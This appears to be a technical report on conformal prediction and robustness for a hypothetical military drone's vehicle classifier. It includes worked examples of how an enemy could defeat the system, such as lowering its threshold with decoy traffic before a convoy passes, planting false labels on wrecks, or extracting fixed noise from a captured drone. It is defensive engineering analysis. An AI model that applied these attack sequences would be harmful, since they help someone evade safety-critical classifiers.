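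Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on NASA measurements of aerofoil noise, with a 90% coverage target. After they changed the mix of test conditions, ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the true values, while weighted intervals covered 90.8%. The weighted intervals used the exact ratio, which a drone's developer would have to estimate.

Coverage also varied more between trials, because the weights make the threshold depend on fewer examples. A common estimate of this effective number is (Σw)²/Σw², which is 250 in the fog example, half of the original 500.

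The problem is worse for rare conditions. If five calibration images show snow and 80% of new vehicles are in snow, each snow image has a weight of 80. A new snow image carries 14% of the total weight. Since its score counts as infinite, no finite threshold reaches 95% of the weight, and the drone has to list all six classes.

Reweighting assumes that an image with a given appearance is as likely to show, for example, a military truck as it was during calibration. This can hold in fog, but decoys violate it. If half of the objects that look like tanks are now inflatable, no set of weights can represent the change, because every calibration image with that appearance shows a real tank. Reweighting can lower coverage further. Decoys add tank-like images, which gives the calibration tanks more weight, and this lowers the threshold if the network recognises tanks easily.

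Barber and colleagues note that reweighting can also correct for a change in the mix of classes, as long as each class looks the same as before.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that standard conformal prediction also assumes new conditions do not depend on which calibration examples the developer drew. An enemy who repaints trucks after watching the drone violates this assumption, because the drone's behaviour depends on its threshold, which comes from those examples.

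Developers who can't estimate the ratio can give recent labelled examples more weight. Barber and colleagues suggest weights that are multiplied by a constant ρ for each step back in time. With ρ = 0.99, the latest example gets a weight of 0.99 and the hundredth latest gets 0.37. If the enemy repainted its vehicles once, just before the last 100 of the 500 labelled encounters, the older 400 examples may no longer be representative. In the worst case, where they differ as much as possible from current encounters, the bound from the previous section guarantees only 15% coverage with equal weights and 59% with these. If nothing changed during or after the 500 encounters, fixed weights keep the full 95% guarantee, but weights based on a wrongly estimated ratio may not.

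Forgetting is too fast when ρ is below 0.95, because the new image then has more than 5% of the total weight and the drone must again list every class.

### Raising the threshold after a miss

Adaptive conformal inference needs no model of the change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the permitted error level after every outcome. A later version moves the threshold itself:

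q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − α)

Here q_t is the threshold at encounter t, η is the step size, and e_t is 1 if the prediction set omitted the true label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.02, a miss raises the threshold by 0.019 and a success lowers it by 0.001, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these steps. If scores lie between 0 and B, a threshold above B puts every label in the set. No miss is then possible, and the threshold comes down. A threshold below 0 leaves the set empty, which forces a miss and pushes it up. The threshold therefore never moves more than one step outside the range from 0 to B. Since its total movement is η times the sum of (e_t − α), the average error over T encounters satisfies

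|miss rate − α| ≤ (B + η) / (ηT)

With scores up to 1 and a step of 0.02, the bound is 51/T. It requires no assumptions about where the images come from, so it holds even if an enemy reacts to every update.

| Labelled encounters | Step 0.005 | Step 0.02 | Step 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | No useful limit | 25.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 20.1 points | 5.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 5,100 | 3.9 points | 1.0 point | 0.2 points |

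With a step of 0.02, the bound still allows a miss rate of 30.5% after 200 labelled encounters. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the prediction sets erratic. With a step of 0.1, for example, a single miss raises the drone's threshold from 0.93 to 1.025, and the drone lists all six classes for the next six encounters.

Gibbs and Candès used the adaptive method, with a step size of 0.005, to predict how much share prices would fluctuate from day to day. They examined 12 stocks and showed four on which the fixed method clearly failed. On those four, the adaptive method's coverage over 500-day windows varied no more than chance would explain. The fixed method's coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell far below its 90% target during the 2008 crisis. The correct answer was available every day in this test, but it would not be on a battlefield.

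### Misses in the wrong place

The bound of 51/T applies to any stretch of encounters, whatever the threshold is at the start. A tighter bound applies from the first encounter if a drone's threshold starts at 0.93. The drone can then have at most 4.5 more misses than the 5% target allows, because four misses in a row raise the threshold above 1 and make the drone list every class. An enemy who wants to hide a convoy would therefore do better to lower the threshold first.

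Driving 300 ordinary trucks past the drone in clear weather can lower its threshold. If the drone covers all of them, the threshold falls from 0.93 to 0.63, and the drone now lists only labels with a softmax score of at least 37%. Then 20 repainted trucks arrive, each with a softmax score of 10% for its true label, so the drone covers them only if its threshold is at least 0.90. It misses 15 of them before the threshold climbs back above that level. Its miss rate over all 320 encounters is 4.7%, which meets the target, but it covered only a quarter of the convoy. It would have covered all 20 repainted trucks if it had kept its original threshold of 0.93.

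*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) measures this kind of failure with the worst local coverage error, which is the largest gap between the miss rate and its target in any window of a given length. This error is 70 percentage points over the convoy's 20 trucks and 10 points over windows of 100 encounters. A tester who runs an adaptive drone through a recorded sequence should report this error for several window lengths along with the average, and should choose sequences like the convoy one.

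### The price of tighter control

If long-run control is too loose, one could require the miss rate to stay closer to 5%. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (November 2026), Gui, Barber and Ma proved how tight this requirement can be before it harms the system in stable conditions. They consider rules that keep the miss rate within κT^(−β) of the target on every possible sequence, where κ is a constant and a larger β means tighter control. They then sum the gaps between a system's true coverage and its target at each of T encounters from one unchanging source.

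For β up to 1/2, the best possible total grows like √T, the same rate as for ordinary conformal prediction with a growing calibration set. Above 1/2, it grows like T^β. The rate changes at 1/2 because chance variation in the number of misses also grows like √T. After 10,000 encounters, a perfectly calibrated drone has about 500 misses, give or take 22, so a rule that allows a deviation of only five has to keep changing sets that were already right.

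Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step is at the tight end, with β = 1. Its threshold moves after every encounter, so its coverage keeps fluctuating even when nothing has changed. Shrinking the steps over time helps, but Gui and colleagues show that these versions still do worse than necessary.

Their alternative uses the ordinary prediction set until one more miss would exceed the limit, then returns every label. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the rule allows between 10 and 30 misses in 400 encounters, around a target of 20. The published method also returns an empty set, which forces a miss, when there have been too few misses. A drone's developer would do better to omit that step, since it makes nobody safer and the upper limit holds without it.

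An even stricter rule caps misses at 5% of encounters so far, checked after every encounter. The first 19 sets must then contain all six classes, because one miss in 19 is more than 5%. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) shows that such a cap makes sets larger even when the developer knows the exact score distribution. The smallest possible total of extra labels over T encounters grows like log T if only the total at a known end date matters, and like T^(1/3) if the expected total must stay low throughout.

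Other variants are designed to react faster. Conformal PID control, based on the controllers engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady, adds a correction for accumulated errors and a forecast of future scores. Forecasts suit patterns such as nightfall, but an enemy can act unpredictably. Some methods run several step sizes in parallel and combine the results, and others control coverage separately for groups such as vehicle classes. All of these methods normally use the outcome of every prediction.

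### Where true labels come from in combat

The drone can receive a vehicle's true class if soldiers inspect the wreck, a second drone flies closer, or an analyst later matches the footage with other intelligence. A second drone may take minutes, while inspection may take days or never happen. TCUQ, the microcontroller method, adapts without these labels, but it controls only how often the system abstains.

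The labels that arrive are a biased sample, because soldiers inspect attacked vehicles but rarely those the drone classified as civilian. Suppose the drone classifies 1,000 vehicles, and soldiers identify the true class of only the 100 that their side attacked. If coverage is 97% for those 100 and 80% for the other 900, overall coverage is 81.7%. The update rule uses only the 3% miss rate from the labeled vehicles, which is below its target, so it lowers the threshold.

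Delay alone is easier to handle. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, give a bound for a threshold that moves whenever a label arrives:

|miss rate − α| ≤ B/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T

where d is the longest delay, counted in encounters. With d = 20 and a step of 0.02, the bound is 71/T instead of 51/T. El Halabi and Brandt analyse a different scheme, which in effect runs a separate sequence of updates for each position in the delay. With a delay of 20 and the same step, its bound after 5,100 encounters is 19 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the single threshold. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) covers the case in which labels later than a fixed deadline are discarded.

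Following up every vehicle may be impossible, so Wang and Simeone also consider a system that can track only K pending cases at once. It chooses at random which cases to follow and gives the labels it receives extra weight to make up for the ones it loses. The number of cases it must track grows only with the logarithm of T/d, so even a few follow-ups could help considerably. The weighting works because the system itself makes the random choice, so it can't correct for labels that are missing because the enemy towed the wreck away.

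### Learning from partial answers

Sometimes an operator picks the right label from the drone's list or reports that none of them fits. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) presents a method for this situation. The software keeps a list of candidate thresholds and draws one at random for each image, favouring those that have done well. If the operator picks a label, the software can check every candidate threshold against it. A report that none fits shows only that every stricter threshold would have missed the true label too.

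The guarantee holds even if an enemy reacts to the drone's earlier choices. In tests on 50,000 ImageNet pictures with an 85% target and 200 candidates, the method approached its target even when the scores changed over time. A comparison method that received every label produced smaller sets. The guarantee is much weaker than the method's test results. At those settings, one term of the bound alone allows about 36 percentage points of extra misses.

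*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) assumes even less feedback. For each image, the system either outputs a prediction set and receives no feedback on it, or requests the true label and outputs no prediction. Over T encounters, it requests labels for a random share of about T^(−1/3), which is 10% for 1,000 encounters and 1% for a million. For the drone, a request could mean sending the image to an analyst and giving the operator no label until the analyst replies.

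With M candidate thresholds, expected coverage is at least

target − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

counting every request as a miss. With six candidates, the shortfall could be 37 percentage points after 1,000 encounters, and it takes about 50 million to bring the bound down to one point. Real performance was again better. Skalse and colleagues trained a classifier to sort requests to a chatbot into 14 safety categories, then tested it on adversarial rewrites from an existing dataset, which phrase potentially harmful requests differently. Its accuracy was 59%, down from 79% on ordinary requests, but coverage stayed above the bound with labels for about 5% of the stream. Adaptive conformal inference produced smaller sets at the same coverage, but it needed every label.

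This guarantee assumes that the enemy fixes the whole sequence of images in advance. The enemy may know the network and the algorithm, but cannot change plans after seeing what the drone does. The guarantee therefore does not apply if a commander repaints trucks halfway through a campaign because of recent losses.

The table compares the bounds after 5,100 encounters with a 95% target and, where it applies, a step of 0.02.

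| Feedback | Possible excess of misses | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss after every encounter | 1.0 point | May react |
| Hit or miss for every encounter, up to 20 late | 1.4 points | May react |
| Hit or miss every time, but the true label only after a hit | More than 38 points, with 20 candidates | May react |
| True labels for a random 6%, with no prediction on those | 21 points, with six candidates | Fixes the sequence in advance |

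None of these rows matches a drone that gets labels only for vehicles its side attacked, but random selection is the most useful idea to borrow from them. If the unit picks one encounter in 20 at random and does everything it can to identify that vehicle, whether or not it was attacked, the resulting labels represent all encounters, and a tester can estimate current coverage from them directly.

### Auditing the old classifier with a few new labels

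A unit that has collected 200 labelled images of repainted vehicles can also recalibrate from scratch instead of updating the threshold step by step. The ordinary conformal procedure restores 95% marginal coverage as long as the new images are exchangeable with future ones. But the old network may now be unreliable on some vehicles and fine on others, and the procedure applies the same threshold to both.

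Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, add a small second model, the audit model, to find the unreliable cases. The developer splits the new images in half and uses the first half to train the audit model to predict whether the old network's top label is right. Its inputs include the old network's softmax scores, their entropy and the distance from the training data. The developer uses the second half for calibration.

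One version uses the audit model to correct the network's probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, the network classifies an image as a military truck, and the audit model estimates a 60% chance that this is right. The corrected probabilities are then 60% for military truck and 40% for the other class, whatever probabilities the network produced. Another version groups images by audit score, for instance above and below 50%, 70% and 90%, and calibrates so that coverage holds within each group.

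These groups depend on the audit model's estimates, which may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues bound the loss of coverage in a group defined by the network's true reliability by

(1 + α) × (share of all images placed in the wrong group) / (share of images in that group)

If a fifth of vehicles are truly unreliable and the audit model puts 4% of all vehicles in the wrong group, coverage for the unreliable ones could be 21 percentage points below target. Two hundred images are few for learning to tell the two groups apart. Splitting them also makes the threshold less certain. The standard deviation of coverage is 2.1 percentage points with 100 calibration images, compared with 1.5 with all 200.

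The audit model suits lasting changes, such as a new standard paint scheme. It needs no access to the original training data and leaves the tested network unchanged. If it uses only outputs that the network already computes, it adds little to the 6 ms forward pass. But it assumes that the enemy does not react to the new calibration, and if the enemy repaints its vehicles again, the developer has to collect more labels.

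### Running updates on a real system

The threshold is a single number. For each pending encounter, the software must also store an identifier, the six scores and the threshold in use. These take about 40 bytes, so 1,000 pending encounters need about 40 KB. The images an analyst needs for identification take far more space and should be kept in the drone's storage or at the base.

Applying updates at the base between flights is usually better than applying them in the air, because a fleet can then pool its labels. Twenty drones that each bring back ten labels a day collect 5,100 labels in about 26 days, while a single drone would need 510 days. However, one bad update then reaches all 20 drones.

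A lower limit on the threshold gives more protection than any refinement to the update rule. If the software never lets the threshold fall below the 0.93 set before deployment, the 300 ordinary trucks have no effect and the drone covers the convoy. As long as each label arrives before the next prediction, this limit ensures that no stretch of encounters contains more than 4.5 misses above the 5% target, which allows at most five misses in any 20 encounters. If labels arrive 20 encounters late, the drone could miss all 20 before receiving the first one. The limit also keeps the sets larger than necessary in easy conditions.

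Capping the threshold at 0.98 keeps the prediction sets informative but removes the coverage guarantee, because the drone can then go on missing vehicles indefinitely. If the threshold stays near 1, the system should instead alert the operator that the classifier no longer works in these conditions.

For every update, the log should record the image, all six scores, the true label, who supplied it, and the threshold before and after. Engineers need the scores to work out what would have happened at another threshold, which they can't do from hits and misses alone. With the scores, an engineer who discovers a batch of false labels can return to the last trusted threshold and replay the sequence without that batch. Testers can use the same replay tool to run hostile sequences through the update rule before deployment, since an acceptance test at one fixed threshold doesn't cover the thresholds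 the drone will use later.

False labels can push the threshold too high or too low. Four labels that falsely report a miss are enough to raise it from 0.93 to above 1, and the drone then lists every class and is useless for a while. An enemy could cause this by leaving misleading markings on wrecks. Pushing the threshold down takes hundreds of labels that falsely report a success, and the lower limit blocks it.

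Inspectors' honest mistakes also shift the true miss rate, because the rule steers the recorded rate to 5%. If inspectors wrongly record 3% of hits as misses, the true miss rate settles near 2% and the sets grow. If they overlook half of the real misses, it settles near 10%. A lower limit on the threshold prevents this increase while conditions match the original calibration, by stopping the threshold from drifting down. In harder conditions, the overlooked misses still keep the threshold from rising as far as it should.

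A unit can require two independent sources to confirm a label before using it, and limit how far labels from any one source can move the threshold in a day. Waiting for the second source delays updates, but under the bound for late labels this does little harm. The daily limit does more harm because it also slows the response to a real change. When labels would move the threshold past that limit, someone should check a random sample of them and then either apply or discard the update.

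## Guaranteeing coverage against bounded perturbations

A threshold update may come too late for a repainted convoy. Robust conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds from the first encounter, as long as no change to an image exceeds a perturbation radius r. The usual target is

P(Y ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃ with ‖x̃ − X‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − α

where X is the clean image, which the camera would have recorded without interference, and x̃ is any altered version of it. The clean image must still be exchangeable with the calibration images.

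The distance is usually the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes in pixel values, which here run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With a radius of 0.25, the enemy can change every value by about 0.0006, a sixth of one step on the usual 256-step scale, or change a single value by a quarter of its range.

### How added noise limits the change

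A network's scores can jump after a tiny change to the image. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the image before the network processes it. If the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.5 per pixel value, the noisy copies of two images 0.25 apart have distributions that overlap by 80%, however many pixels the images have. Any yes-or-no outcome that has probability β on the clean image therefore keeps a probability of at least

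Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ)

on the altered one, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At r = 0.25, for example, an outcome with a probability of 98.4% can fall to 95% but no lower. The bound depends only on the noise, so it holds for any network.

Researchers first used this to certify single labels. The software classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. If that label's true share of the noisy copies is p, it stays the most common within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 0.5 when σ is 0.5 and p is 84%. Estimating p precisely takes many forward passes. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on replacing this sampling with a prediction, reports that the original method used up to 100,000 samples per ImageNet image and more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images. At 100,000 samples per image, the hypothetical drone would need ten minutes for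 each one.

RSCP, introduced by Gendler and colleagues in 2022, applies smoothing to prediction sets. It averages each label's nonconformity score over many noisy copies of the input, then raises the threshold to allow for the largest change a bounded perturbation could cause. With r/σ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.963. With the plain softmax score, the drone would list every label with an average probability of at least 3.7% instead of 10%.

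*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) pointed out a gap in the guarantee. The proof uses the exact average, but software averages a limited number of copies, and RSCP did not account for the resulting error. The paper's correction adds a margin of √(−ln b / (2N)), where N is the number of copies and b is the accepted chance of a larger error. With 100 copies and b = 0.1%, the margin is 0.19, which pushes a threshold of 0.90 above 1, the highest possible score, so the set contains every label. The corrected baseline produced such sets in the paper's tests, and Yan and colleagues had to transform the scores or retrain the network to make the sets informative.

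*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) introduced CAS, which tightens the bound by using the whole distribution of scores. An average of 0.5 can mean that every noisy copy scores 0.5, or that half score 0 and half score 1. RSCP uses only the average, so it must allow for a rise to 0.69 in both cases, even though the average can't change in the first.

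CAS also maintains coverage when an enemy has altered a limited number of images or labels in the calibration set, by choosing the most cautious threshold consistent with that many changes. This makes the prediction sets larger, so it would not help against an enemy who plants absurd labels to make the drone list every class.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, report that such methods need around 10,000 samples per image to keep the sets acceptably small. Their method, BinCP, needs about 150 on CIFAR-10 because it counts the noisy copies that score above a threshold instead of averaging their scores. If ordinary calibration accepts a label when at least 60% of the copies give it a softmax score above 10%, BinCP lowers the required share to 40% to allow for a perturbation with r/σ = 0.5, before a small correction for sampling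 error. The drone would still take 900 ms to run 150 passes.

### One noisy pass

RCP1 needs only one pass per image. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, achieve this by bounding the coverage of the whole procedure instead of each score. It works as follows:

1. Train the network on noisy images, or put a denoiser in front of it.
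2. Add fresh noise to each calibration image, run it through the network once and record the true label's score.
3. Replace the target 1 − α with the higher nominal level Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ), and set the threshold at that level.
4. Add fresh noise to each new image, run it once and list the labels as usual.

At r = 0.25, the nominal level for a 95% target is 98.4%, and the smoothing bound ensures that coverage falls no lower than 95%. This result holds even though the set is more likely to contain the true label for some images than for others, because the bound is a convex function of β. Suppose half of the images have a 100% chance of coverage and half have 96.8%, for an average of 98.4%. After the worst perturbation, the chances are at least 100% and 91.2%, which average 95.6%.

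The table gives the requirements for a 95% target at a noise level of 0.5.

| Radius | Nominal level | Fewest calibration images | Threshold with 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 | 476th score |
| 0.25 | 98.4% | 62 | 493rd score |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 244 | 499th score |
| 1.0 | 99.99% | About 7,500 | None; list all six classes |

The drone's calibration set therefore limits the radius to about 0.6. More noise would allow a larger radius, but a standard deviation of 0.5 is already half the full brightness range and could hide a distant truck only a dozen pixels across.

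On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a 90% target and a noise level of 0.5, the sets averaged 2.7 labels at a radius of 0.06, 3.7 at 0.25 and 5.3 at 0.5. Halving the noise gave smaller sets at the smallest radius (2.2 labels) but larger ones at 0.25 (4.2). With a 95% target and the higher noise level, the sets averaged 4.8 labels at 0.25 and included all ten at 0.5. The last result probably occurred because the calibration set had only about 205 images, fewer than the 244 required. A developer should check that the calibration set is large enough before concluding that a network can't handle a given radius.

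One pass takes 6 ms and 60 mJ on the drone, while 100 passes take 600 ms and 6 J, which is 30 times its limits for time and energy. Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate that RCP1 would process 5,000 ImageNet images in 2 minutes 46 seconds on an H100 data-centre processor, using a denoiser and a large vision transformer. They estimate that BinCP would take almost six hours on the same setup to produce comparable set sizes, using 128 samples per image. RCP1 also has to generate a random number for every pixel value, and the developer should include this step when timing it on a low-power chip.

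RCP1's main drawback is that its sets vary more with the noise than BinCP's do. The drone might list one label for a truck in one frame and three in the next, even if the truck looks identical. This variation does not reduce average coverage, but a careless rule for using the sets can. If the noise causes a 5% chance of omitting a truck's true label in each frame, the chance that at least one of ten frames omits it is 40%. Software that acts on the first single-label set it gets would therefore be wrong far more often than one would expect from the coverage target.

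The guarantee also holds only on average over the noise. If the noise is fixed, an enemy who knows the pattern can choose a perturbation that defeats the guarantee. Storing one noise pattern in the software to make results repeatable would create this weakness, since an enemy could read the pattern from a captured drone. The drone should instead draw unpredictable noise after taking each picture. Testers should also use attacks designed for smoothed networks, as the RCP1 experiments did, because ordinary attacks are weaker against them.

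### Robust risk control and approval of labels

The same argument extends conformal risk control, which limits an average loss, to altered images. For a loss between 0 and 1, the developer calibrates to the stricter limit Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ). The RCP1 paper tested this on street scenes, where software had to mark pixels that might show a pedestrian and miss at most 15% of pedestrian pixels on average. With a radius r of 0.06 and a noise level σ of 0.25, the stricter limit is 10.1%. The marked area grew from 19% to 25% of the image, although pedestrians filled only 1.6%. The result comes from one split of 300 images, with 100 for calibration.

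ProxC, a newer method from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), decides whether to approve a label as stable instead of returning a prediction set. It limits the share of inputs for which the software approves a label that an attack has changed. Calibration uses the full smoothing certificate but needs no true labels, because it checks only whether labels change. In use, approval takes one pass.

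On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70.1% of images, using 2,000 passes for each. ProxC approved 56.1%, with a measured false-approval rate of 2.3% against a limit of 5%. It needed 50 passes to choose each label, which would take the drone 306 ms. A variant called ProxC-A gets both the label and the approval from a single pass.

About one approved label in seven was wrong, and only 48.5% of the images had labels that were both approved and correct. The limit on false approvals is an average, so the rate for rare classes can exceed it.

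### Networks with a built-in limit

Another approach is to limit how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, without adding noise. A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L × d. Most networks other than transformers are L-Lipschitz for some L, but computing the smallest such L is impractical and the usual estimates are very loose. Developers can instead train a network whose layers keep L at 1.

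Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, use such networks in their method, lip-rcp. Their nonconformity score for a label with logit z is

s = 1 − sigmoid((z − b)/T)

where b and T are constants that the developer chooses. The score changes by at most r/(4T) within the radius. With T = 0.1 and r = 0.02, for example, the limit is 0.05, so the developer raises a threshold of 0.90 to 0.95. After training, the network runs with ordinary weights, and the drone needs one pass and the usual comparisons.

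At a radius of 0.02 and a 90% target, lip-rcp's sets on ImageNet averaged 111 of 1,000 labels, with 97.4% coverage on unaltered images. It took 0.012 seconds per image, while CAS took 7.92 seconds and returned all 1,000 labels. The comparison puts CAS at a disadvantage because it ran with 1,024 samples, a number at which its sets are known to grow sharply. Still, 111 labels are of little use to an operator, and the radius is less than a tenth of the 0.25 in the RCP1 example.

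In the RCP1 paper's comparison on CIFAR-10 at small radii, RCP1 gave smaller prediction sets than lip-rcp. But RCP1 used a large transformer, which may account for much of the difference.

The main drawback of lip-rcp is that it requires retraining, so a buyer who must keep a delivered network unchanged cannot use it. Its guarantee also covers only the ℓ2 norm. If the network is converted to 8-bit numbers, rounding can make an output jump after a tiny change in the input, so the developer would have to bound the rounding error and add it to the threshold. Rounding inside the network does not affect the proof for RCP1, as long as the software adds the noise before running the network and calibrates the converted network.

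In principle, formal verification avoids retraining. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses software that analyses a network's arithmetic to bound its scores for inputs close to each image. One version does all of this analysis during calibration, so it would add no computation on the drone. But verification scales poorly with network size, and Massena and colleagues could not apply it to ImageNet.

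### Auditing ordinary prediction sets

A buyer may prefer to keep small, ordinary prediction sets and use the audit from Massena and colleagues to find out how much coverage an attack could remove. The tester needs a second set of labelled images not used in training or calibration. For each image, the tester adds the largest possible change to the true label's score and counts the image as safe if the result is within the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90 and a maximum change of 0.05, every image whose true label scores 0.85 or less is safe.

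The tester then subtracts an allowance for sampling error. If 450 of 500 images are safe, the audit guarantees coverage of about 84% under attack, with 95% confidence. That confidence applies to all radii at once, so the tester can plot guaranteed coverage against radius without choosing an attack strength beforehand. The images must be independent draws from one source. The audit also requires a valid limit on how much an attack can change the scores, which is easiest to get from a Lipschitz-bounded network.

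Earlier attempts at such an audit contained an error. In a theorem on the coverage of ordinary sets under attack, Gendler and colleagues calculated a lower limit from the calibration data, but their proof used a lemma that holds only for numbers fixed in advance. True coverage can therefore fall below that limit. One proposition in the CAS paper has the same error. Calculating the limit from a separate set of images fixes it. The error affects only these audits, not the enlarged sets that CAS produces, but a supplier cannot prove a claim about ordinary sets by citing either result.

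### Calibrating on attacked images

A simpler option is to attack the calibration images and then calibrate as usual. If the enemy uses the same attack at the same strength, the calibration images are exchangeable with the new attacked images, and the ordinary coverage guarantee holds. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studies what happens when the enemy's attack differs in strength from the one used in calibration.

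Coverage rose with the strength of the attack used in calibration. For a 90% target, a suitable strength kept coverage between 87% and 93% over a range of enemy attacks. According to the theory, a stronger calibration attack shifts this range of attacks towards stronger ones without widening it. Hitting the target exactly requires knowing the strength of the enemy's attack. Also training the network on attacked images made the prediction sets smaller.

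This adds no overhead on the drone, but gives weaker assurance than smoothing or Lipschitz bounds. The theory assumes small attacks and smoothly varying scores, and the experiments used a single-step attack. An enemy who searches more thoroughly within the same radius could lower coverage further.

*Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (Ghosh, Shi and colleagues, 2023) also relaxes the requirement, by protecting against most perturbations around an image instead of all of them. That may suit sensor noise or vibration, which aren't designed to produce the worst case as an enemy's attack is.

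### Nets, decoys and new vehicles

Most methods armies use to avoid recognition change an image by more than a small pixel norm allows. Suppose a truck fills 50 × 50 pixels of a colour image, and a camouflage net changes each of its 7,500 pixel values by 0.2. The distance is 0.2 × √7,500 ≈ 17.3, or 69 times a radius of 0.25. Even turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives a distance of 1.

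Increasing the radius to 17.3 would not work. At a noise level of 0.5, the nominal level would be so close to 100% that no realistic calibration set would be large enough to set a threshold. Raising the noise in proportion to the radius would obscure the truck in the image.

The coverage guarantee does not extend to decoys or new vehicle types, however large the perturbation radius. A decoy's true label differs from that of the vehicle it imitates, and a new vehicle type may have no clean version that is exchangeable with the calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues state this limit for ProxC, which assumes that the enemy does not control the distribution of clean inputs.

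Defenders of these methods can reply that small perturbations are still worth guarding against, because an enemy who can alter the image data between camera and classifier could fool an unprotected network with changes too small for a human to notice. Adding noise also helped beyond what the theory guarantees. In the CIFAR-10 attacks, prediction sets from networks with noisy inputs kept more of their coverage than ordinary sets did, even without a raised threshold. This is a reason to include such a network in a field trial with real nets, but it doesn't show that the network will pass.

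### Guarantees for wider shifts and patches

Some guarantees allow larger changes if only some of the images undergo them. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe a shift by two numbers. Every true label's score may rise by up to ε, and a share ρ of encounters may change in any way at all, including their labels. If F(t) is the share of original scores at or below t, coverage with threshold q is at least

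F(q − ε) − ρ

To keep 95% coverage with ρ = 3% and ε = 0.02, the developer takes the threshold for 98% coverage, which is the 491st smallest of 500 scores, and adds 0.02. This requires no extra computation on the drone.

Because ε measures a change in score, it can describe the effect of a net better than a pixel norm can. A developer could photograph the same trucks with and without nets, choose an ε that covers most of the score increases, and set ρ to cover the rest. Both values would still be estimates for the nets photographed.

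The share ρ counts against the 5% error that 95% coverage allows. Once ρ reaches 5%, only a threshold that admits every class guarantees that coverage, and even that threshold fails for decoys if the classifier has no decoy class.

Patch defences assume that the enemy can change only a limited area of the image but can change the pixels there by any amount. *PatchCensor* (2021) assumes a square patch but extends to any shape that fits inside a rectangle of limited size. *CertVLA* (2026), a defence for robots that act on camera images, uses a fixed set of masks chosen so that, for any allowed patch, at least one mask hides it completely. It accepts the prediction under one mask only if that prediction stays consistent when each of the other masks is added.

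These methods protect individual predictions, not the coverage of a set, but their assumption fits a sticker or painted panel much better than a pixel norm does. They do not help when a net covers the whole truck, because any mask that hides the net also hides the truck. With 16 masks, checking each mask and each pair takes 136 passes, or 816 ms on the drone. A computer at the base could run this check on stored images, but the drone would need a much faster version in flight.

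## Making the choice for three devices

A buyer can rule out most uncertainty methods before measuring anything. The six questions below start with those that rule out methods with the least effort.

### Six questions in order

1. May the developer retrain the network? If not, the options are temperature scaling, a last-layer Laplace correction, a conformal threshold and Monte Carlo dropout, which, as Klein notes, a developer can simply switch on in a finished network. That works only if the network has dropout layers.
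2. How many forward passes fit? The developer divides the time limit by the time of one pass on a hot device, then does the same for energy and memory. The smallest result is the answer.
3. How many independent labelled examples exist per class? A class needs at least nine for a 90% coverage target and 19 for 95%. *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles* (2026) counts each complete solution of a physics problem as one example, however many points it contains. The drone's encounters count in the same way.
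4. Will true labels arrive from the field, and when? Without them, nobody can update the threshold or check coverage, so the claim needs an expiry date.
5. Which enemy actions must the claim survive? A noisy pass with a raised threshold covers tiny pixel changes. Nets and paint require field trials, and the claim should exclude decoys.
6. What happens when the system abstains? If an analyst can check 50 of the day's 1,000 images, the system may abstain on at most 5%.

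| Method | Passes per image | Extra memory | Retraining | Data needed | Strongest checkable claim | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | One number | No | A few hundred labelled images | Confidence matches accuracy in tested conditions | Distribution shift |
| Monte Carlo dropout | T | None | Only to add dropout | Labelled images for a threshold | Uncertain images include a stated share of errors | Shift, or a new dropout rate |
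| Deep ensemble | M | M − 1 networks | Yes | Training set | Labels are right at a stated rate when all members agree | New errors that members share |
| Last-layer Laplace | About 1 | About 1 MB on the drone | No | Training features | Confidence matches accuracy in tested conditions | Shift |
| Variational network | One per sample | One number per weight | Yes | Training set | Uncertain images include a stated share of errors | Shift |
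| Evidential network | 1 | Almost none | Yes | Training set | Errors score higher than correct labels at a stated rate | Shift, or new training settings |
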